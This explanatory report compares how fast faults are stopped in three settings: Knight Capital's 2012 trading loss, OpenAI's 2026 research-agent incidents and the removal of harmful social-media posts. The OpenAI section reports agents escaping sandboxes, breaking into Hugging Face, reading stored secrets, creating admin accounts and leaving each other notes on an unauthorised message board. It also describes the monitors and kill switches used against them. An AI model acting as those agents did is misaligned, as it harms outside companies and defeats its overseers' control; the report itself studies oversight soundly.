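| About 9:35 to about 10:15 | Staff look for the cause, and remove the new code from the seven updated servers | Assessment |
| No published time | Someone decides to cut SMARS or the firm off from the market | Decision |
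| About 10:15 | The unintended orders stop | Suspension |
| Following days | Knight disposes of the unwanted shares | Correction |

Detection took five minutes at most, leaving at least 40 minutes for everything after it. Most of that time probably went on assessment, because Knight's staff could see that something was wrong but not where it came from. The unwanted trades collected in an internal account, the 33 Account, which also held positions from other sources. Knight's main monitoring tool fell behind when trading was heavy and gave inaccurate reports. It sent no automatic alerts and did not display account limits, so staff had to remember a limit to notice that trading had passed it. According to Bloomberg News' *Knight Trading Loss Linked To Dormant Software*, which relied on two unnamed people, staff looked through eight sets of software before they found the cause.

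It is unclear who made the final decision to stop the orders. The SEC writes that Knight stopped sending them, but according to the account quoted by Slashdot, NYSE called Knight several times before deciding to shut the firm off. Both may be true of different parts of the morning.

### Why the engineers worked on a live system

Knight had no procedures to guide its staff through a serious incident, and none for halting SMARS when it behaved strangely. The firm left the problem to its technology team, who tried to find and fix the fault while SMARS was still connected to the market. The SEC concluded that these engineers needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Without it, an engineer would have had to rely on his or her own judgement to interrupt genuine customer orders, and could understandably have spent another few minutes looking for the bug instead.

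One attempted repair made the fault worse. The code Knight had introduced that morning was a natural suspect, so staff uninstalled it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Orders carrying the flag kept arriving, and without the new code they started Power Peg on those servers too, which spread the fault to all eight. If incoming orders were spread evenly across the servers, eight times as many would now have triggered Power Peg.

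This rollback failed because the change had two parts, the code and the meaning of the flag, and the engineers reversed only the code. Disconnecting SMARS would have stopped the orders even if no one knew the cause. The SEC does not say when the engineers removed the code, so the share of the loss caused by the removal is unknown.

### What each minute cost

A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes averages about $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, a stop at 9:35 would have limited the loss to about $51 million and saved about $409 million.

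Knight could have based a loss limit on an earlier incident. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. If Knight had set that amount as the most it was willing to lose in one incident, the formula for steady harm, T = B / r, would have given an allowable delay of 44 seconds, too short for people to detect, assess and stop the fault. The SEC found that after the 2011 loss, Knight fixed the system involved but did not consider whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

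The true rate of loss varied. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues report an analysis comparing trading volume across all NYSE stocks with the average of the previous seven days. Volume was 12% above average in the first minute and 116% above it by the third. It peaked at 9:58, when it was six times greater, and was close to normal by 10:15. This suggests that the first five minutes did less damage than the average rate of loss implies, and that an early stop would have saved more than $409 million.

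But volume is only a rough guide to the loss, which also depended on the prices at which Knight could sell the shares. Goldman Sachs agreed to buy them at a discount, and a smaller position would presumably have been easier to sell. Knight first put the loss at $440 million. *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012) reports the firm's later figure of $461.1 million, which agrees with the SEC's, plus a $143 million charge for damage to its brand and competitive position.

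Knight's trades also affected other traders. In 37 stocks, they made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%, so some people paid too much or sold too cheaply while others gained. The NYSE identified irregular trading in 148 stocks but canceled trades in only six, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big losses from trading glitch send Knight Capital shares plunging*.

### Checking each order before it leaves

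A rule meant to prevent this kind of loss was already in force. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). It applies to brokers that can trade directly on an exchange, and requires controls that are "reasonably designed" to block two kinds of order:

- orders that would take a customer or the broker itself past a credit or capital limit set in advance
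- erroneous orders, meaning those outside set limits on price or size, whether singly or over a short period, and those that look like duplicates

Brokers must also document the controls and review them at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that they comply.

Software makes these checks before each order goes out and rejects any order that would break a limit. This prevents the harmful trade without anyone having to notice, assess or decide anything. People use their judgement beforehand, when they set the limits.

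Knight had such checks in the systems that passed orders to SMARS, but the fault occurred after them, inside SMARS. The SEC suggested comparing the orders that left SMARS with those that entered it. A limit on the size of single orders might well have missed the fault, because the problem was the number of child orders. Knight's price control blocked orders more than 9.5% away from the best price in the market, but it did not cover the 212 orders because they had arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction.

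Knight had also set a $2 million limit on positions in the 33 Account, but had not linked it to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, long and short combined, growing by nearly $2.5 million a second on average. At that rate, an automatic limit would have tripped in less than a second, and even at a hundredth of that rate, in under a minute and a half. One of Knight's trading groups already had such automatic shutdowns for some of its strategies.

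Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty equaled about 70 seconds of losses at the average rate, so it added little to the firm's own reasons for installing better limits.

### Kill switches and trading halts

If a bad order gets past the checks, two other controls can stop the trading. A kill switch cancels one firm's unexecuted orders and can block new ones. A trading halt, also called a circuit breaker, suspends all trading in a stock or in the whole market.

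| Control | Trigger | Time to act | What it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | An order would break a set limit | Before the order reaches the market | That order, or all new orders from the firm |
| Kill switch | A person's command, or a limit linked to the switch | Almost immediate once triggered, but a person may take minutes to decide | One firm's unexecuted and new orders |
| US single-stock pause | The price reaches the edge of its permitted band and stays there | 15 seconds | All trading in the stock, for five minutes |
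| US market-wide halt | The S&P 500 share index falls 7%, 13% or 20% in a day | When the index reaches the level | All share trading, for 15 minutes or the rest of the day |

The NYSE offers its members both automatic limits and a kill switch. Under the *Rules of the New York Stock Exchange LLC*, a firm can cap the total value of its purchases and sales in a day. It chooses in advance whether a breach triggers only a notification, a block on new orders, or a block plus the cancellation of existing orders. After a block, trading cannot resume until the firm consents. The cap includes orders still waiting to be executed, which Knight's own position limits did not count.

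These controls are optional, but a firm gains no speed by declining them because the exchange checks every order anyway, as NYSE explained in an SEC filing. PolicyRisk's *NYSE Brokers Get Risk Remote Control Upgrade* (2026) reports that the exchange extended the controls available to floor brokers in March 2026. A firm as large as Knight would need a high daily cap for ordinary business, and a fault could do serious damage before reaching it. The NYSE rule therefore lets firms set separate limits for parts of their business, and a tight limit on one router would act much sooner.

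A kill switch cannot undo completed trades. Had Knight used one at 9:35, it would still have owned everything it had bought by then.

Fidelity, an investment firm, lists the US market-wide halt levels in the table as current. Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) says the 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day, and not after 3:25 p.m., while a 20% fall at any hour closes the market for the day. For single stocks, *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide for investors, defines the band as a percentage above and below the average price over the previous five minutes. The percentage is 5%, 10% or 20% for most stocks, and higher for some low-priced ones.

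Halts of this kind would have been a poor defence against Knight's fault. According to the SEC, Knight's trades contributed to price moves of more than 5% in 75 of the 154 stocks, so many of the others may not have moved enough to trigger a halt. A price that drifts over 45 minutes can also stay inside a band that moves with it. Even if trading had paused, SMARS would still have been running when it resumed.

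### The rules in the EU

EU law places more of the duty on the trading firm. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* requires every firm that trades by algorithm to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. The firm must be able to tell which algorithm sent each order, which Knight's staff struggled to do. It must also limit the price, value and volume of its orders and the number of messages it sends. Its monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of an event, a period in which Knight lost about $850,000 on average.

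The regulation also requires a throttle that counts how often an algorithm repeats itself. After a set number of repetitions, the system must switch off automatically until a designated employee turns it back on. SMARS completed about 1,500 trades a second on average, so a hypothetical throttle set at 1,000 trades would have stopped it in under a second.

These duties are still current. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, published a briefing on them in February 2026 because national supervisors had applied them differently (ESMA, 2026). CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* reports that firms must have "hard blocks", which reject an order automatically, while ESMA only strongly recommends "soft blocks", which warn the trader first. Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* says the briefing draws on a review that followed a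 sudden crash in Nordic share prices in 2022.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to have policies for managing volatility, suspending a member's access and making members operate their own kill switches. ESMA proposed more detailed rules on circuit breakers in a final report of 10 April 2025 (Regulation Tomorrow, *ESMA Final Report on SI notification, the volume cap and transparency calculations*, 2025). The draft rules would require exchanges to set up trading halts, price collars or other mechanisms (CMS, *ESMA’s Final Reports on Order Execution Policies, New SI ITS*).

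### Do halts make traders rush?

Some economists object that a halt can worsen the volatility it is meant to calm. If traders expect trading to halt at a 7% fall, those who want to sell have a reason to sell at 6%, and their selling pushes the price towards the threshold. Researchers call this the magnet effect.

*Critical Market Crashes* gives the argument that trading halts allow brokers time to contact their clients, obtain new instructions and collect additional margin (the deposit that covers possible losses). It also notes that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers in 1987 and still suffered some of the largest losses in that year's crash. These losses are weak evidence that halts do harm, since countries with more fragile markets may have been more inclined to adopt them, but they are a reason not to rely on halts to prevent a crash.

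Studies of price limits, which forbid trades beyond a set price but don't necessarily stop trading, also disagree. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reviews them and calls the evidence controversial. Some simulations found that limits spread volatility into later trading, while another study found no such effect when prices hit the lower limit. The four US market-wide halts in March 2020 don't resolve the disagreement, because nobody can observe how far prices would have fallen without them.

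The magnet effect depends on traders seeing the threshold approach, so it is a much weaker objection to a limit inside one firm, because outsiders don't know where the limit is or how close the firm is to it. If a firm-level stop makes a large broker suddenly withdraw its orders, however, other traders may have fewer people to trade with and the broker's customers may have their orders go unfilled. The EU regulation therefore requires firms to be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorderly trading, and to have another way of managing the orders and positions left behind.

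## AI agents: OpenAI's research systems, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and use security weaknesses, and the agents looked for answers outside it. The alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came eight days after the break-in began. In September, another OpenAI agent reached the internet without permission. A monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours.

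### Three warnings before the break-in

OpenAI's technical report on the July incident lists the main events by date and gives the times of many to the minute, in Coordinated Universal Time.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet by an unintended route, and around the same time an internal team observes unauthorised internet access | Early sign |
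| 27 June | A security tool sends an alert, and on-call staff let the test run continue | Early sign |
| 4–5 July | A shared internal service fails under heavy agent activity, and responders find signs of a break-in there | Early sign |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | Restart |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again | Onset |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Harm to an outside company |
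| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool sends an alert | Detection |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs | Suspension begins |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face break-in | Assessment |
| 20–29 July | OpenAI blocks new ExploitGym runs and shuts down the research models involved | Suspension continues |

The team that noticed the problem in May had also seen an agent using an unauthorised message board, where agents left each other notes. In June, responders traced the alert to an ExploitGym run and also found a message board, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. After the outage in July, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator access to the failed service.

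Knowledge of the message board and of what the agents' communication meant did not reach the leaders of the response on 5 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published on 26 August. Responders rebuilt the service and fixed the weakness they had found, but agents got out again less than 47 hours after the service came back online.

OpenAI took 22 days to begin stopping the tests if the June alert counts as the first usable signal, or 5 hours 34 minutes if the 19 July alert does. The June alert came before the break-in, much as Knight's emails came before the market opened. Stopping the run that triggered it would not have been enough to prevent the incident, which METR (2026), a research organisation that investigated the agents' behaviour, traces to ExploitGym runs launched from 7 July onwards. But a stop in June would have given staff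 a reason to find out what the agents were doing before anyone started another run. It would also have caused little disruption, since no customer depends on an internal test.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its summary that they "should have".

### An alert six days after the break-in ended

The 19 July alert came too late to help Hugging Face, which had already dealt with the intrusion. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, says the attack ended two days after Hugging Face detected it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it went public on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe.

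The alert concerned unusual account activity inside OpenAI's research systems, so staff could not have seen the connection to Hugging Face from it. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response.

The agents were still active inside OpenAI while responders investigated the alert. At 14:43, 2 hours 40 minutes after the alert, agents read 956 stored secrets, a term that covers passwords and access keys. Responders began stopping the runs almost three hours later.

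Even then, the suspension took days to complete. OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July, and by 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work involving that family of research models. They later found one more version and shut it down on 29 July. If OpenAI had treated the 23 July report as final, that version could have kept running.

OpenAI attributes the late detection partly to a gap in its monitoring. It already used chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads the reasoning a model writes out as it works. This covered many training runs and most internal coding, but not the tests involved in the incident.

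Most of what outsiders know about the response comes from OpenAI. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check key findings, while METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour. But OpenAI limited that examination to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excludes the 19 July alert and everything staff did after it.

### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

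In August, OpenAI published a rule for the most serious alerts from its chain-of-thought monitors, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary. These alerts page staff at any hour, and the staff may end the experiment. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is a form of provisional stop that uses a time limit instead of an explicit estimate of how likely the fault is.

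In June, the on-call staff judged that stopping was unnecessary. Under the new rule, they could have kept a run going only by showing that the alert was a false alarm. An engineer who is still unsure after half an hour no longer has to justify interrupting a colleague's work.

If OpenAI had applied the rule to the 19 July alert, staff would have had to pause "the relevant activity" by 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the stored secrets. But nobody had linked the alert to ExploitGym by then. Without knowing which activity was relevant, staff might have had to pause far more than one test. OpenAI said in August that it was building tools to find and halt tests by type of work, type of agent or task.

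The 30 minutes also exclude some earlier delays. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect concerning activity. If notification and the decision each took the full half hour, a run could continue for an hour after detection. OpenAI says it is working on ending tests automatically when staff do not answer a page, and that it eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe cases.

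### Fast detection and a slow stop in September

The next incident came on 20 September, 25 days after OpenAI published the rule. An agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot from an environment that should have kept it offline. According to OpenAI, as quoted in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), its monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, and "[t]he run was killed 2.5 hours later".

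The total exposure time was about 2 hours 48 minutes, and detection took 9% of it. If OpenAI had halved the detection delay, the agent would have run for about 7 minutes less. Halving the time between the start of the review and the stop would have saved 75 minutes.

The long final interval led OpenAI to revise its procedures for intervening, according to *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, an article from the Romanian news agency Mediafax. *מודל פרץ מגבלות*, an article from the Israeli news site Arutz Sheva, gives a possible reason for the delay, citing Fortune magazine. A mechanism that should have stopped the training automatically did not work as intended, so engineers had to end the run by hand. That may not account for the whole interval, since engineers can usually end a run by hand in much less than two and a half hours once they decide to.

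If the alert belonged to the most serious class, the 30-minute rule required a pause about 45 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot. The run continued for about two hours after that point. Ending runs when nobody answers a page would not have helped, because somebody responded within three minutes. A timer that ended the run after 30 minutes unless a person cleared the alert would have covered this case, if the timer worked.

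OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models. According to Mediafax, the company does not plan to train the model from the September incident any further, and will start a new run when research resumes.

### When detection is still slow

Detection was fast in September because OpenAI had extended its monitoring after July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a layered system. The first layer looks for patterns in a model's internal activity, and other models then examine the monitored model's reasoning and tool use. Investigative agents can read the full transcript and decide whether a person needs to step in.

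OpenAI tested the system by replaying the recorded activity from July. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI's actual response times, about five and a half hours in July and two and a half in September, were both much shorter than that margin. An earlier alert would therefore have done much more to protect Hugging Face than a faster way to stop the tests.

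OpenAI ran the replay itself, after it had studied the July records and improved its monitors' ability to find that kind of behaviour. A replay of one incident also can't show how the monitors would perform on a different fault, or how often they would interrupt harmless work.

Other cases from the same year took much longer to detect. Mediafax reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, while reviewing its models' past activity. It told the Australian government 30 days after that, on 10 September. The authorities said that the agent had not accessed any individual's personal data.

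After the September incident, OpenAI also found similar cases, and its monitors had not flagged all of them at the expected severity. Some alerts had been wrongly counted as failed attempts because the agent did not get the information it was looking for, even though its requests had gone out. A serious event labeled low severity might not trigger a page, and then the 30-minute limit would never start.

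### A stop within 35 seconds

In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that can cut off a job's access to the model doing its work. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* explains how it works:

1. Each job receives an identification number when it starts.
2. Before a model produces output for the job, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue.
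3. A person or a monitoring system can order a stop, after which Control Room refuses further requests from that job.

OpenAI says a model can make further progress for at most 35 seconds after the order to stop. The delay exists because the software stores recent permissions for a short time so that Control Room can handle the volume of requests. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026), OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. It has installed Control Room across its research systems and designed it so that model output also stops if Control Room fails.

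The 35 seconds cover only the last part of the response. If most of the two and a half hours in September went on a stop mechanism that didn't work, Control Room could remove nearly all of that delay, but it would change very little if staff spent the time deciding whether to stop. If an alert came after 15 minutes, staff took the full 30 minutes allowed to decide, and the stop took another 35 seconds, the exposure time would be just under 46 minutes.

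The agent in Cursor deleted the database in nine seconds, so even a 35-second stop would have been too slow. Cutting off a model also doesn't remove what its agents have already set up. In July, OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Staff would still have to look for such accounts after using Control Room.

### Time-to-review-and-patch

Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research want companies to report this whole interval to governments. They call their measure time-to-review-and-patch and calculate it by adding three lags.

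| Lag | Part of exposure time | September incident |
|---|---|---|
| From the agent's action to the monitor's flag | Detection delay | Up to 15 minutes |
| From the flag to human review | Detection-to-intervention latency | 3 minutes |
| From review to mitigation | Detection-to-intervention latency | About 2.5 hours |

The total equals the exposure time if mitigation means stopping the harm, but it is longer if mitigation also includes repairing the fault, so companies would need to agree on an end point before anyone could compare their figures. Separate figures for the three lags would be more useful than the total alone, because a total of 2 hours 48 minutes could come from a slow monitor and an instant stop, which would need a different repair from the one OpenAI needed in September.

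Until somebody intervenes, the agents keep working and making decisions. Pistillo and colleagues call this period unintended "Handoff", their term for companies' delegation of AI research to AI agents. They suggest that a lengthening time-to-review-and-patch could alert governments that a company's reviewers can no longer keep up.

OpenAI's rival Anthropic reports that its staff review about 50 transcripts of agent activity a week. At that rate, reviewing 5,000 flags from a single incident would take 100 weeks, or nearly two years. If more than 50 new flags arrived each week, the backlog would keep growing.

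However, staff may be able to review far more than fifty a week. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and automated filtering and AI-written summaries reduce these to the few that people see. Pistillo and colleagues accept in a footnote that reviewers and the company as a whole could plausibly work faster in an emergency, but doubt this would be enough.

The number of reviewers needed depends on the deadline. Suppose, for illustration, that each review takes 30 minutes. Five thousand reviews would then take 2,500 hours, so about 63 people could finish them in a 40-hour week. A large AI company could probably find that many. To finish within 30 minutes, it would need 5,000 reviewers working at once.

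Staff may not need to read every flag before they act. If all 5,000 came from one run, reviewing a few might justify stopping it, and staff could read the rest later. The queue is more dangerous when the flags come from hundreds of unrelated runs, because each run needs its own decision. Pausing every run with an unreviewed flag would contain the harm, but it would also halt much useful research if most of the flags were false.

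Reviewers can take the most serious cases first if the severity labels are right. The cases that OpenAI's monitors underrated in September would have gone to the back of such a queue. More sensitive monitors would catch more of these cases but also lengthen the queue. Long waits may lead companies to let AI agents stop runs without human review, and Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report those decisions separately.

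Speed is also a poor guide to the quality of reviews. A reviewer who wrongly clears a real alert after three minutes improves the company's average response time while the agent keeps working. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose a second measure: companies would plant known flaws in their agents' work and count how many get past both the monitors and the reviewers. US airport security already does something similar by projecting images of fake weapons onto officers' X-ray screens. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not extensively evaluated its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

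## Harmful posts: what a delay in removal costs

Users supply the harmful posts, and the platform's automated decision system spreads them by choosing which posts to show. Removing a post prevents only the views and shares still to come. A post eventually stops attracting views even if nobody removes it, often within hours, so a late enough removal prevents very little. Knight's fault, by contrast, could have kept losing money until somebody stopped it.

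### How quickly a post finds its audience

The consultant Scott Graffius, in *Half-Life for Posts on Different Social Media Platforms*, defines a post's content half-life as the time it takes to receive half of its total engagements, such as likes, comments and shares. *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) cites his 2023 estimates for six platforms.

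| Platform | Half-life | Time until a post has had a quarter of its engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter (now X) | 24 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Facebook | 105 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Instagram | 20 hours | 8 hours |
| LinkedIn | 24 hours | 10 hours |
| YouTube | 8.8 days | 3.7 days |
| Pinterest | 3.75 months | about 1.6 months |

The last column shows how long a platform can take to remove a harmful post before a quarter of the damage is done, assuming that the engagement still to come halves with each half-life. The limit is 10 minutes on Twitter and nearly four days on YouTube.

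The estimates are rough. In an early edition, Graffius took his YouTube figure, then six days, from a 2010 article and several other figures from marketing blogs. In *Lifespan (Half-Life) of Social Media Posts*, Graffius (2021) averaged the figures from his sources where they disagreed. The order of the platforms is probably more reliable than the exact times.

### How many further posts a removal prevents

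Harmful posts also prompt other harmful posts. Schneider and Rizoiu model this in the way epidemiologists model an infection:

1. A harmful post directly prompts n further harmful posts on average, such as replies and reshares.
2. Each of those prompts n more, so the expected total, counting the first post, is 1 + n + n² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − n). They take n to be less than 1, so every chain eventually dies out.
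3. The platform removes the post after a delay D. By then the post has already prompted n(D) others, and it prompts no more.
4. The platform also removes each of those others after the same delay, so the expected total falls to 1/(1 − n(D)).

Comparing the two totals gives the share of harm avoided:

(n − n(D)) / (1 − n(D))

Take two posts that have already prompted 90% of their direct replies when the platform removes them.

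| | More viral post (n = 0.8) | Less viral post (n = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct replies before removal, n(D) | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Expected total without removal | 5 posts | 1.67 posts |
| Expected total with removal | 3.57 posts | 1.56 posts |
| Harm avoided | 29% | 6% |

Removal cuts direct replies by a tenth for both posts, but it prevents a larger share of all replies to the faster-spreading one. The missing replies never prompt replies of their own, and the platform also cuts short the replies that did appear, so the second generation is 19% smaller and the third 27% smaller. These later generations make up more of the faster-spreading post's total.

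Part of the gap arises because the formula includes the first post in both totals. No removal can prevent that post, and it makes up most of the less viral chain. If only the later posts are counted, the platform avoids 36% of the harm in one case and 16% in the other.

Schneider and Rizoiu fitted the model to tweets from the second half of 2022. They collected 479,051 posts with the hashtag #climatescam, which people use to deny climate change, and 278,899 with #americafirst or #americansfirst, which carry nationalist politics. The typical climate post had an n of 0.75, and the typical nationalist post 0.44. Half of the direct replies appeared within 7.5 minutes for climate posts and 14 minutes for nationalist posts. They calculated that removing harmful posts after 24 hours would avoid 29% of the harm under the climate hashtag and 13% under the nationalist ones. To avoid 20% of the harm,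 a platform could wait more than a day to remove harmful climate posts but would have to remove nationalist ones within 2.2 hours.

A day is about 190 times the climate posts' half-life, so it is surprising that removal still achieves anything by then. The reason is the curve that Schneider and Rizoiu chose. They assume that replies arrive in a rush and then trickle in for a long time, so that the share still to come after a delay D is

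(c / (c + D))^θ

They set c at 30 seconds and estimated θ from the data. For the typical climate post, θ is about 0.25, so 14% of direct replies are still to come after a day. If the number still to come halved every 7.5 minutes instead, almost none would be left by then. The next table applies their formula to other delays.

| Removal after | Harm avoided, #climatescam | Harm avoided, #americafirst |
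|---|---|---|
| No delay | 75% | 44% |
| 10 minutes | 58% | 30% |
| 1 hour | 47% | 23% |
| 24 hours | 29% | 13% |
| 1 week | 20% | 9% |

Cutting the delay from a day to an hour would save about 18 percentage points for the climate posts, while cutting it from a week to a day would save only 9. Schneider and Rizoiu suggest that people who report harmful posts should focus on those with an n above 0.8. This would be hard with a new post, because n becomes clear only as replies come in. They also found highly viral posts under both hashtags, so a platform can't watch just one topic.

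### Christchurch: the copies outlast the original

The formula assumes that the platform finds and removes every harmful reply and copy as promptly as the original. If the platform removes only the original, the share of harm avoided falls to n − n(D). In the worked example, the share falls from 29% to 8% for the first post and from 6% to 4% for the second.

On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. According to Facebook's statements in the following days, the broadcast lasted 17 minutes and drew fewer than 200 views while it was live. The first user report came 29 minutes after the broadcast began, too late to shorten it. Facebook removed the video after the New Zealand police contacted the company. By then, it had about 4,000 views.

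Before Facebook knew about the video, someone had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site, where Facebook could not remove it. Users also uploaded copies to Facebook itself. The company removed about 1.5 million in the first 24 hours, including more than 1.2 million that its software blocked during upload. The remaining copies, up to 300,000, stayed up until Facebook found them.

Facebook blocked copies by comparing each upload with a digital fingerprint of the original. As with a computer worm, one fingerprint covers every identical copy. But people edited the video or filmed it playing on a screen, and Facebook counted more than 800 visually distinct versions. Each new version brought a new detection delay, because it could spread until somebody identified it and added its fingerprint.

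### Facebook after the Capitol riot

Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, measured how much engagement Facebook's removals prevented around the storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Another research team had taken daily snapshots of public posts from 2,551 American news publishers and influencers. Goldstein and colleagues worked out when each missing post had last appeared, then used the average growth of surviving posts from the same page to estimate how much more engagement it would have received. They generally used a separate growth curve for viral posts.

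Posts received 90% of their engagement within 30 hours. Before the riot, the posts Facebook removed had typically been online for 21 hours, and removing them prevented only about a fifth of their predicted engagement.

| Period | Posts removed | Average time online | Predicted engagement prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 December – 3 January | 3,843 | 23.7 hours | 21.2% |
| 4–11 January | 1,171 | about the same | 25.8% |
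| 12–15 January | 2,300 | 152 hours | 14.9% |

On 11 January, Facebook announced that it would remove content containing "Stop the Steal", the slogan of people who claimed that the presidential election had been rigged. The next day it began removing many older posts, and nearly half of the removals came more than 30 hours after posting. These late removals prevented 0.60% of the posts' predicted engagement. The number of removals rose sharply that week, but the additional removals had almost no effect on engagement.

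Facebook also took longer to remove the posts that drew the most engagement. Before the riot, 61 of the 3,843 removed posts were viral, but they accounted for 45% of the engagement. They stayed up for 31 hours on average, about seven hours longer than removed posts as a whole. In the hour before its typical removal time, a viral post gained 1,583 engagements, while an ordinary one gained 7.5. Removing one viral post an hour earlier would therefore prevent as much engagement as removing about 200 ordinary posts an hour earlier.

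Daily snapshots can miss posts that Facebook removed within hours, so the figures may undercount its fastest removals. But a post could also have stayed up for as much as a day after its last snapshot, so its removal may have prevented less than estimated. The researchers could not see who had deleted a post, although they argue from the pattern across publishers that Facebook removed the vast majority.

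### How long illegal posts stay online in the EU

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, created a public database in which platforms explain their moderation decisions. In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied entries from 2024 for content that platforms had classed as illegal. They measured the delay from the date of posting to the date the platform acted. To estimate the average delay, they fitted a curve in which a fixed share of the remaining posts disappears each day.

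| Platform | Records | Estimated average delay |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days |

Truong and colleagues call these estimates optimistic because some posts stayed up far longer than the fitted curve implies. They excluded X because its entries showed suspicious patterns.

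The ranking of platforms is a limited guide to how quickly they remove dangerous material. Copyright violations made up 92% of YouTube's records, with an average delay of 276 days, so YouTube's overall figure mostly reflects copyright cases. For hate speech, the delay was 12 days on YouTube and 10 on TikTok. On average, TikTok removed content that endangered children after one day, terrorist content after 8 days and fraud after 54. The records are also a small and possibly unusual sample, since platforms class more than 99% of the content they moderate as a breach of their own terms rather than as illegal.

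To find out how much such delays matter, Truong and colleagues simulated a network of 10,006 accounts with about 1.8 million follower links taken from Twitter data. Simulated users post, read their feeds and reshare posts that are appealing, recent or popular. At each step the platform has a fixed probability of removing each illegal post, and a removed post disappears from every feed. The researchers ran the simulation 70 times for each average delay and compared the results with 70 runs without removals.

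When removal took less than nine hours on average, it cut the amount of illegal content in users' feeds, the number of times users saw it and the number of people it reached by roughly 95–100%. When removal took an average of one day, it cut views and reach by only about 60%. Truong and colleagues write in their introduction that removal has a negligible effect after "a couple of weeks", but the figure in their results is 46 days. The 46-day figure refers to the amount of illegal content in feeds. Removal loses its effect on views and reach faster as the average delay lengthens to a few days, which may explain the shorter figure. By either figure, the average delays on Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube were too long to limit the spread.

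Removing a post late can still reduce harm. An intimate image can hurt the person in it for as long as anyone can find it, even if nobody has shared it for months. The simulation measures spread, not this continuing harm. It also assumes that illegal posts are as appealing as legal ones, which is probably wrong in different directions for pirated films and child abuse images.

Most of the delay seems to come before the platform knows about the post. Truong and colleagues note that most platforms report a median response time of under 24 hours after a notice. Crowell & Moring's *Notice and Action Mechanisms in the DSA* gives 27.7 hours for Facebook. Medians and averages from different sets of posts can't be compared exactly, but if Facebook had acted on every notice immediately, the average illegal post might still have stayed up for about 30 days instead of 31. The detection delay is far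 longer than the detection-to-intervention latency, so finding posts sooner would help much more than processing notices faster.

### Why the estimates differ

All three studies estimate what removal achieves after about a day, and their answers range from 13% to 60%.

| Study | Timing of removal | Quantity reduced | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and Rizoiu | Exactly 24 hours after posting | Harmful posts, including those that other posts prompt | 13–29% |
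| Goldstein and colleagues | Median of 21 hours | Engagement with the removed posts | 21% |
| Truong and colleagues | Average of one day | Views of illegal posts in a simulation | about 60% |

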